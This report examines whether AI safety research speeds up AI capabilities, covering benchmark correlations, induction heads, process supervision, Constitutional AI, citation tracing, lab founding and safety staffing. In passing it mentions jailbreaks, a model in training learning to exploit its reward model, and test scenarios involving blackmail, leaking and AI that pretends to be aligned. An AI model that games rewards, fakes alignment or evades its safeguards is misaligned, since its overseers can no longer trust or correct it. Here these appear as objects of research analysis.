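The informative experiment is to test the same model's capability before and after applying a safety method. But this measures the change in only one model. Estimating how many days the method sped up or slowed AI progress also requires knowing what other researchers and companies did with it.

Safety research may speed up AI progress even when the property it improves has a low correlation with a model's general ability. For example, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) has little to do with general ability, but a company that trusts its safeguards may release a model sooner.

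### Newer tests of the same idea

The models in the Safetywashing study are now at least two years old, and researchers have since repeated parts of it. The single capability score has held up fairly well. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that principal components only summarise scores, whereas statistical models of underlying abilities can be tested against the data. The capability score is therefore a convenient average that may not correspond to any single ability.

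The closest thing to a replication is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after dropping those with too little spread or unreliable formatting. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The exceptions were benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

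A benchmark can be misclassified, as the widely used bias benchmark BBQ shows. One of its questions tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with capability was 76.8% for BBQ questions that give enough information to answer and −37.3% for the ambiguous ones.

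Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did. So some of the agreement between safety and capability benchmarks may come from shared formats, such as multiple choice.

The safety benchmarks that don't track capability also have little in common with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks given to 134 models measured three separate abilities, and that the ability behind TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses requests. Because "safety"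 in these tests mostly refers to several unrelated things, nobody can sort research by how much it improves a model's safety in general.

Correlations measured across only a few models can be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Two of their safety measures seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Similarly, the correlation between knowledge scores and safe behaviour in fictional blackmail and leaking scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, so their middling correlations could easily shift with a different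 set, though those above 80% are much less likely to be due to chance.

### Sorting by a ratio

Many methods advance both safety and capabilities, so sorting them into one category or the other is unhelpful. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short forum post, proposes comparing how much a method improves the chance of a good outcome with how much it speeds up AI. On this view, RLHF is both an alignment method and a capability method. The complaint against RLHF is that it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the alignment needed to control a system far more capable than people.

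In the notation from the start of the report, the ratio is b/N, and a method is worth having if this ratio exceeds c, the risk that each day of earlier arrival adds. People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the research if they estimate c differently. The ratio also doesn't measure scale, so a method with a high ratio can still shorten the time available by months.

The post applies the idea to safety jobs in labs. It predicts that, by default, people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. People who have many ideas and drop them easily should do better than people attached to one big idea, because they have more projects to choose from. This is plausible, but the post includes no data on which projects people picked.

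Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommended improving the balance between safety and capability, and advised cautious researchers to avoid capability externalities altogether. They answered the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable models by arguing that many neglected safety problems don't require them, and that other researchers will supply the capabilities anyway. The second argument relies on replaceability, as Christiano's defence of his RLHF work did.

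### Should researchers look for methods that do both?

The alignment tax is the extra developer time or computing power, or the lost performance, that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, as *Alignment Tax* explains. The best case is usually taken to be no tax, since then nobody has a reason to skip alignment.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from September 2024, argues for methods that make a system more capable because they align it. It claims that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to stop, and that companies will reliably adopt a safety method only if it helps them compete. A method that improves both safety and capability would therefore spread even to companies that care little about safety. The post's main example is RLHF. It also quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training improved large models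 but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable.

The same post reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work. The survey shows what people in the field find acceptable, but alignment researchers are not neutral judges of whether their own work is harmful.

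One commenter objected that a method should not get credit for everything its components can do. For example, an agent might think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether it is ethical slows the agent slightly. The commenter suspected that RLHF is similar, and that raters told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would produce a model at least as capable. The reply was that RLHF accounts for most of the difference in behaviour between GPT-4 and its base model, a difference that goes far beyond refusing some requests.

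There is also evidence against any general rule. *LSSF* (2026) found that some of the changes safety tuning made to a model's parameters lowered its general ability.

Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very advanced AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The post's defenders accepted this and said they welcomed only methods whose safety benefit comes with the capability gain, not every capability gain from alignment research. One of them, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, suggested building agents whose goals include other agents' welfare, which might also make them more socially competent. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* has since made the case for the idea to policymakers and investors. The company does alignment research, so it has a stake in the claim.

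The terms "negative alignment tax" and "capability externality" largely describe the same thing, a safety method that makes models more capable, and both imply a positive N. Hendrycks and Mazeika see the gain as a risk to keep small, while the post presents it as the reason companies will use the method. Which view is right depends on whether AI can be slowed down at all, and halt advocates reject the assumption that it can't.

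### Authors who grade their own side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. One question is how the work improves safety more than general capability. Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, answered in *Representation Engineering* that the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour.

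It also asks authors to name a way the work could speed up general capabilities or bring the danger itself closer. Their answer was that companies or countries may race harder if people become less worried about AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. This is close to the halt advocates' political complaint, and no benchmark would measure it.

The next four checkboxes cover whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study, whether it helps with general goals, whether the ability in question correlates with general intelligence in people, and whether it improves safety by advancing other capabilities. The many general goals listed include helpfulness, reasoning, planning and carrying out clear instructions.

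The sheet makes authors think about side effects before they publish, but they grade themselves, and the written answers leave them a lot of room to justify their work. OpenAI's researchers could have defended InstructGPT there by writing that RLHF took little extra computation and mainly changed how the model responded. The checkboxes are stricter, because the researchers would have had to tick that RLHF improves helpfulness and instruction following, which it plainly does. But a tick records only that a side effect exists, so a method that helped launch an industry would get the same tick as one that made a single model slightly more helpful.

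## Can the spread of ideas from safety research into capability research be traced?

How much a side effect matters depends on who picks up the method and what they build with it. When the research is public, citations record part of this history, and later researchers sometimes explain what they took from the work. For ideas that came out of safety work, such as induction heads, step-by-step supervision, Constitutional AI and capability evaluations, one can usually document the first step or two of their spread. The rest has to be inferred, including how much later the same developments would have happened without the safety work, which N depends on.

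### Induction heads and cheaper architectures

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which use attention heads to look back at earlier words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, examines one kind, the induction head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will follow again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat".

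Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They tracked 34 models through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. They had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlations for large ones, and they called their case preliminary and indirect. They gave safety as their reason for the work, since understanding the structures that produce a model's output may help people fix its problems more systematically.

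Nine months later, a group based mainly at Stanford used the finding to design a kind of model that needs less computation. Attention compares every word with every earlier word, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space layer keeps a running summary instead. This takes much less computation for long texts, but it had produced worse language models. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why.

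Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction test, a model must name the symbol that came after a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the recall test, it sees a list of letter-number pairs and must give the number paired with a particular letter. Existing state-space layers did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to store what followed an event and compare symbols across a sequence. They then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

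| Layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

The first step is well documented. Fu and colleagues credit the Anthropic paper when they introduce the tests and say that the tests motivated the design, but they don't say whether they would have found the problem without the paper. The recall test, which comes from earlier work by other researchers, already showed that the older layers lagged behind attention, though by less. The last column also suggests that the new layer mattered less than the headline result implies. The H3 model that beat the Transformer kept two attention layers, and a model that combined two attention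 layers with the older Gated State Spaces did almost as well.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 two months later, and three people worked on both papers. It describes its test tasks as coming out of interpretability research and cites the induction heads paper as one of four examples. The Hyena model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation, but it had only 335 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's size.

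After that the record becomes harder to interpret. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes H3 as the first state-space model to close most of the gap with attention, and FlashConv, a fast routine for running such layers on graphics chips, as a direct ancestor of the routines in later designs. Fu and colleagues published both in the same paper, but FlashConv is an engineering advance that does not draw on induction heads, so a count of citations to the paper would mix the two. Nobody has shown that either H3 or FlashConv helped a frontier model gain abilities sooner, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about the architecture of their best systems.

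### Step-by-step supervision and reasoning models

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision tells the reward model only whether the final answer is right. Process supervision tells it whether each step is right, which here meant that contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model then scores a new solution by the probability that every step is correct:

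score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a score of about 0.60. If one of the ten has only a 10% chance, the score falls to about 0.06.

A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the best. The process reward model's picks were right on 78% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it got 73%, compared with 64% for the outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues also preferred process supervision for safety reasons. They argued that it makes the reasoning easier for people to follow and rewards the model for steps that people endorse, while a model rewarded for results may learn to get them by exploiting a flaw in the test. They called the better performance a negative alignment tax and hoped that it would encourage others to adopt process supervision.

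In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. Outsiders can only guess whether process supervision contributed, because OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1. The earlier work may have had some influence, since "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023) also came from OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was a coauthor. But the paper deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, though it called this a natural next step.

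The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers rewarded a model for correct final answers and a simple format, without judging the reasoning in between. This approach, called outcome supervision, had done worse in OpenAI's comparison. During training, the model's score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

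DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process reward models and abandoned them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct, because human labelling doesn't scale and automatic labelling may be unreliable. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model. They cautioned that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and said process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them.

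DeepSeek's success shows that a company could build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. It is weaker evidence of when one would have appeared, because DeepSeek published after o1 had shown that long reasoning improves results. Ideas can also spread through models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages they trained on, and acknowledged that their own model might have learned from them. To check, they ran similar training on a small mathematics model released a month before o1, which could not have learned from any reasoning model's output. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Copied text from reasoning models therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but other companies may still have learned what to try from o1's announcement.

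DeepSeek's paper cites Lightman and colleagues for both the method it abandoned and the 500 held-out problems it used to test its models. Anyone counting citations would record both as influence. The 2023 data is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains reward models on part of the step labels and tests on the same 500 problems. The 2023 paper's influence on later research into process supervision is therefore easy to document, but its influence on the pace of frontier model development is not.

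### Constitutional AI and feedback from models

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles and an AI model's judgements, with no human labels for harmful answers. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, which may become necessary once models can do things that people cannot easily check. They also wanted to be able to change the training goal without collecting new human labels, which a product team with no interest in safety would want too.

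DeepSeek later used a model's judgements to train for ordinary helpfulness. Its researchers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. The passage describing this does not cite *Constitutional AI*. The judge's instructions came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model grades the answers of others.

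DeepSeek's researchers may have got the idea of having models grade other models from benchmarks that did so for reasons unrelated to safety. Or the idea may have become so familiar by 2025 that nobody thought it needed a citation. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation": the more thoroughly a field absorbs a result, the less often people cite its source. If this happened here, the citation record understates Anthropic's influence because that influence was so large.

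### Capability evaluations

METR is a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, mainly to help companies and governments anticipate dangerous abilities. In an online discussion of how much safety research speeds up AI, one commenter said that METR's leadership underestimated how much the organisation was contributing to acceleration. The commenter also argued that, in general, people who think hard about advanced AI speed it up by laying out a roadmap that others follow. The commenter did not explain how METR's work had this effect or estimate its size.

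An evaluation could speed up progress by giving companies a target to train for, or by producing a chart that convinces investors that AI is improving quickly. Both effects would be hard to trace, because a company has no reason to announce that it built training tasks to resemble METR's, and investors don't write papers citing what influenced them. The same chart might also persuade officials to regulate AI, which would slow it down. The spread of the induction heads idea into capability research can at least be seen in a published paper, but one can only guess whether METR's evaluations sped up progress, slowed it or had no effect.

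### Recent cases from interpretability and automated research

Soares's 2023 warning about interpretability implies that interpretability research should by now be improving how companies train models, but there is little public evidence of this. *From Insight to Action*, a paper from April 2026, directly attempts such an improvement. It proposes choosing training data according to features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate parts that people can often interpret. But it says that earlier work had mostly used such features to steer finished models or to improve safety training, and that there was not yet a general way to guide training with them. This describes only published research, and a company that had found such a method would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

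Automated alignment research may matter more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods to fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour. They usually took no more than a working day, and their methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the same tests. In an early trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored close to the released model on alignment.

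The agents' methods largely preserved general capabilities, so the paper documents no capability gain. Any gain would come from reusing the set-up, in which an agent proposes a training method, scores the result and tries again. An agent could do the same with a coding benchmark as its target. But capability teams are building their own research agents, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether those teams learned anything from the safety version.

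### What citations can and cannot show

Economists have had a similar problem tracing the spread of inventions, because knowledge can pass from one firm to another without a recorded sale. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patent citations to trace it. They compared patents that cited an earlier patent with control patents of similar age and technology that did not. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same geographic area as the original, even after excluding companies' citations of their own patents. They concluded that knowledge tends to spread locally at first.

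A later survey by Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty asked inventors about the citations in their own patents. The inventors recognised no flow of knowledge behind about half of them. Lawyers and patent examiners add citations, so an inventor may never have seen a patent that her own patent cites. Researchers also cite papers out of courtesy, to satisfy reviewers, or to show that they know the field.

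Noise like this matters less when a study averages over thousands of patents and compares them with controls. A study of AI could copy the 1993 design by matching capability papers that cite safety research with similar papers that do not. This might show which labs and subjects safety ideas reach first. It would help less with estimating N, because a few results such as RLHF may account for most of the effect, and an average over hundreds of papers reveals little about any one of them. For a single result, it is better to read how later authors say they used it, as with H3.

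Patented inventions are easier to trace than AI research in one respect, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, while an AI company can keep a training method secret indefinitely. If an alignment method makes a company's internal coding assistant follow instructions better, its engineers may work faster without anyone outside learning why. Researchers also share know-how in conversation, which papers record only in their acknowledgements. Lightman and colleagues thank Jonathan Uesato, the lead author of an earlier comparison of process and outcome supervision, for feedback and discussions, but the acknowledgement doesn't include what they learned from each other.

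Merton argued in 1961 that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently, and that some discoveries seem to be exceptions only because the others stopped working on them once someone published. If AI research works this way, most discoverers are replaceable.

Three groups worked on process supervision between April 2022 and May 2023, but theirs were not independent discoveries in Merton's sense. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit concerned with AI alignment, argued for it in April 2022. Uesato and colleagues tested it on school arithmetic problems that November, and OpenAI's paper by Lightman and colleagues followed in May 2023. The OpenAI paper cites both earlier works, and Uesato's co-authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. The sequence suggests that removing any one group would have delayed the idea only slightly.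 It doesn't show how soon researchers with no interest in safety would have found the idea, so we can't use it to estimate N for the whole field of safety research.

### The technology tree

Even a complete record of who learned what from whom would not be enough to determine N. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (Steiner, 2023) explains why by comparing research to the technology tree in a strategy game. Each technology makes others easier to reach, and some at the far end are superintelligent AI. The player wants humanity to reach a safe version before a dangerous one. Other players want profit, knowledge for its own sake, or superintelligence of any kind as soon as possible. In this picture, a result's value depends on which later results it helps to unlock and on what the other players do next.

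A small example shows how much the position in the tree matters. Suppose a safety team publishes result S on day 0, which someone else would otherwise have found on day 300. Capability C takes 100 days to build once its ingredients are available. Capability research produces another result, T, on day 200, whatever the safety team does.

| What C needs | Day C arrives with the team | Day C arrives without it | N |
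|---|---|---|---|
| S, and nothing else will do | 100 | 400 | +300 |
| Either S or T | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| Both S and T | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| Both, but T arrives on day 400 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The safety team does the same thing in every row. The record would also be the same in the first two rows, because in both cases the researchers who built C would have used S and cited it. Nobody would have needed T, so their paper would not show that T could have replaced S. In the last row they would cite S as essential, even though S had not made C arrive any sooner. The record of H3 likewise shows that Fu and colleagues used the induction test, but not whether the older recall test would have led them to the same design.

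Steiner also separates two ways safety research helps capabilities. Some alignment research, such as RLHF, is useful to others for its original purpose. Other research is a step towards alignment that can serve different ends. For example, someone might study how to make models robust to unusual inputs as part of a plan for safe AI, and a capability researcher might use the result to make models work in new settings. Steiner worries less about small improvements to existing products than about results that unlock new abilities. That priority is sensible, but these effects take the longest to appear and are the hardest to attribute.

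### Should safety researchers publish less?

If the effects are this hard to see, the cautious policy might be Soares's, which is to keep private any findings that could help capabilities. The argument is that capability researchers will probably eventually find any idea that is important for building advanced AI, but secrecy gains time, and safety researchers can return to the subject once somebody else has published.

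The usual reply is based on headcount. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability research would gain at most about 10%. Their safety papers should add less than that, since they don't aim to improve capabilities. If keeping results secret halved safety progress, the field would be accepting a large loss to avoid a small speed-up in capabilities.

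The calculation is easier to examine as a formula:

speed-up = k / R

Suppose there are R capability researchers for each safety researcher, and a safety researcher's published work adds k times as much to capability progress as a capability researcher's work does. Safety publications then speed up capability progress by k/R, which is 1% when R = 10 and k = 0.1. With the same R, the speed-up reaches 10% only if safety papers help capabilities as much as capability research does, and 50% only if they help five times as much.

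Critics of the calculation use RLHF to argue that k can be larger than one. The person who made the calculation accepted that a k above one would change the answer but doubted that RLHF was such a case. He thought people worried about safety had plausibly sped AI up substantially, but by doing capability work themselves, which the formula does not count.

Steiner disputes R. He put the ratio of everyone who works on AI to safety researchers at roughly 300,000 to 300, or 1,000 to 1, which would make the speed-up from safety work negligible. But most of those people do work with little bearing on superintelligent AI. He noted that a large machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was a fiftieth of that subfield. Most of the 50 were about present-day applications. He guessed that a safety researcher's result competes with the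 work of only about ten others moving in the same direction.

His figure is a guess, and the crowd has probably grown since 2023, when fewer people in the industry openly aimed at superintelligence. One participant in a later discussion therefore expected safety researchers to cause less acceleration. Another replied that many of the newcomers follow trends and contribute few original ideas about where AI is going, so there may still be few people who matter.

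The formula and the crowd estimate use averages, while the argument for secrecy depends on rare results with a large k. Withholding only those would do little harm to safety research, but someone has to recognise them in advance. Olsson and colleagues' paper described how models copy patterns, and a reader in March 2022 might not have guessed that it would help researchers design an alternative to attention. If Habryka's memory is right, RLHF researchers misjudged their own method in the same way.

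Steiner thinks people should mostly avoid research that would be harmful for others to know about, rather than do it in secret, though he accepts that a surprising result can be a good reason not to publish. He also thinks hoarded secrets lose their value quickly. If so, other people soon discover most of what safety researchers withhold, and both the harm of publishing and the benefit of secrecy are small.

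## How should people who move between safety and capability work be counted?

Safety work also affects capability research when people move from one to the other. A researcher may enter the safety field because she fears what AI could do, then take a job training larger models or start a company that trains them. Whether we conclude that the field has sped up AI depends a good deal on whether we count that later work as one of its effects.

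### The argument from shares

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, someone asked Christiano how his research might turn out to have harmed the long-term future. He applied the headcount argument to himself. He said that even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI moved faster. He was therefore comfortable with the balance unless alignment work wasn't really helping, in which case he would have more important reasons to stop. He also suspected that people who worry about accidental harm often greatly overestimate it, because changing the world a lot usually takes deliberate effort.

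He listed five ways his research could have made things worse, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was crowding out people who would have done better alignment work. The last was that alignment techniques might significantly hasten dangerous AI, either because developers need them to build anything with a big impact or because the promise of usable AI encourages developers to build more of it.

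Someone in the same session replied that if people worried about AI safety are broadly right, then they are right about some important things that most machine learning researchers have got wrong, so they may be able to contribute as much as a much larger fraction of the field. The commenter granted that Christiano's overall point still stood. A participant in a July 2026 online discussion appears to have been referring to this comment when they said that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, had predicted quite a bit of acceleration and that her prediction had aged well.

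The disagreement fits in a formula. Let s be the fraction of people advancing AI who came to it through worry about safety, and let m be how much each of them contributes compared with an average colleague. Their share of capability progress is

share = sm / (sm + 1 − s)

Suppose s is 2%. Their share is also 2% if m is 1, but it is 17% if m is 10 and about half if m is 50. Christiano's argument depends on m being fairly close to 1, and the reply gives a reason to doubt that. But a researcher with unusual foresight who stays on a safety team may add little to capabilities, however large her m would be in another job. So the reply matters most for people who go on to do capability work, and the most prominent of them founded companies.

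### Founding a lab

Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, which they described as dangerous corporate control of AI, according to Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, 2026). Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused lab, saying that OpenAI had become too commercial. The safety motive is clearer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose founders objected to Google's control of AI and also talked about the separate fear that nobody will be able to control it.

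Before they started Anthropic, several of its founders did some of the most consequential capability work of the period. Dario Amodei co-wrote an early agenda for practical safety research in 2016. In 2020 he, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown co-wrote OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. Brown and Amodei were also the first and last authors of the GPT-3 paper a few months later. The two papers gave any company with enough money a reason to build larger models.

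Anthropic has since said that it might prefer a transition that takes centuries rather than years or decades, but that it has to prepare for the outcomes it expects. It also acknowledged that its work on AI development may bias those expectations. This bias matters because people who expect rapid progress regardless of what they do will not think they caused much of it.

In the July 2026 discussion, one participant said that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the last decade's capability progress and that both have close ties to safety researchers. Another argued that helping to create the labs is capability work, so the safety community did a very significant fraction of the decade's capability work. On this view, an estimate that leaves out the founding of these labs will badly understate safety work's side effects on capabilities.

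Founding a lab changes the total so much because it brings in other people's work. A count of individual careers includes perhaps a dozen founders, but attributing their companies to the safety field adds all the work of thousands of later employees.

Counting all of those employees overstates the founding's effect, though, because most of them would have used their skills elsewhere. For example, with invented numbers, if a new lab hires 1,000 capability researchers and 800 of them would have done similar work at Google or a university, the founding added 200 researchers. A headcount also leaves out any extra money the company attracted and anything its rivals did to keep up. I would guess that the rivalry mattered more than the hiring, but nobody has measured either.

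### Should training programmes answer for the labs?

The same dispute now extends to programmes that recruit and train safety researchers. The best known is MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that such programmes are underrated. The grantmaker's team gave more than $150 million in 2025 to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes.

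One reader asked to what extent these programmes also feed people into capability work. Another wrote that earlier efforts of this kind, loosely construed, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That reader wasn't sure the foundings should be counted, but thought that if they are, the efforts have probably done far more harm than good so far.

Habryka replied that if the costs are counted that broadly, the benefits should be too. The same efforts created a community with a long public record of worrying about AI, and people now turn to it when deciding what to do. He thought this might be worth more than the acceleration, although he also found it pretty plausible that the net effect was strongly negative. Another participant agreed that the benefits should be counted as broadly as the costs, and doubted that avoiding the acceleration would have gained much useful time.

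Habryka's rule is fair, but the benefits he lists don't make AI arrive later. They belong in b, the amount by which the work directly lowers the risk, while the foundings belong in N. Someone can accept his rule and still conclude that the safety field brought advanced AI forward by years.

Several people in these discussions think the problem is mostly in the past, because many more researchers now take human-level AI seriously. One of them explained the foundings similarly, saying that safety researchers did a small share of all capability work but a much larger share of the work done by the few people who then took human-level AI seriously.

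The participant who thought that most newcomers only follow trends pointed to Anthropic. Its staff took recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) more seriously than their rivals did, which the participant said helped the company catch up from far behind. That is a plausible account of the past, but it is a weaker reason for concern now, because other labs no longer need a safety researcher to bring the idea to their attention. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026) reported in September that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own measure.

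The argument that the concern has faded is fairly convincing for a typical recruit, but less so for the rare person who might start a company. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises that around 10% of the programme's alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and people who can do that could also found other kinds of company.

Habryka would judge each programme by where it sends people. He is wary of programmes that mostly send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and more hopeful about those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. His test requires knowing where people end up.

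### How many safety staff do the labs have?

The labs don't publish how many of their employees work on safety. When they declined to tell Olson, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

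Glass.ai's broad definition covered keeping AI tools secure, aligned with human values, and from sending users into psychosis. The firm also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who hunt for bugs for rewards. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that it embeds safety across all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of staff whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

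*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only teams working full-time on technical AI safety or interpretability. It estimated that Anthropic had 40 such people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, out of about 600 worldwide. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Readers thought the figures for the labs were low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author acknowledged that he might be missing many employees who spend only part of their time on safety.

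Anthropic has 40 safety staff by one definition and 119 by another. It says that both the broader figure and the idea of a separate safety function are misleading. The 3.4% share is also hard to interpret because the 11,000 figure covers all staff, including salespeople and lawyers. Safety staff presumably make up a larger share of researchers.

Reorganisations can change the count without changing anyone's work. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July 2026. Counting by department might now show fewer safety staff at OpenAI even if the same people carried on with the same projects.

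Computing power might be a better guide than job titles. Scripps News reported that Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. But monitoring is only one part of safety work, and the figure doesn't show how many people do it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power, but its list doesn't include staff numbers.

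### Where do the alumni go?

MATS has published more about its alumni than the labs have about their staff. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, 49% of respondents said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. The *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* followed a smaller group who had stayed on for extra months. An outside analyst went through the profiles of 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS, and judged for himself who worked in safety.

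| Source | What counted as safety | In safety | In capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MATS alumni impact analysis* | Alumni's own description, including independent research | 78% | 1.4% |
| *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* | Full-time AI safety work within five months | 61% | Not reported |
| *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* | Working "directly in AI safety/security" | About 80% | Not reported |
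| MATS career data, cited by a commenter in 2026 | Employed in a safety role | 8 for every 1 in capability work | 1 for every 8 in safety |
| Outside analyst, nine programmes | Analyst's judgement | Not comparable | About 4.5% at frontier labs outside the safety teams |

The share of alumni working in safety looks stable at around 80%, but the share in capability work seems to vary. If about 80% work in safety and the ratio of safety to capability workers is eight to one, about 10% work on capabilities, seven times the figure in the 2024 survey. The difference may be because people changed jobs, alumni who left the field were less likely to answer a survey, or the career data used a different definition. The analyst's 4.5% covers only frontier labs, so it is probably a low estimate of all capability work, although some of those 30 or so people may do neither safety nor capability research.

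All of these figures count a safety job at a frontier lab as a success. Most of the people in the 2024 extension hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and did. Someone who wants AI development halted and thinks safety staff help the labs would count the jobs they hoped for as harmful.

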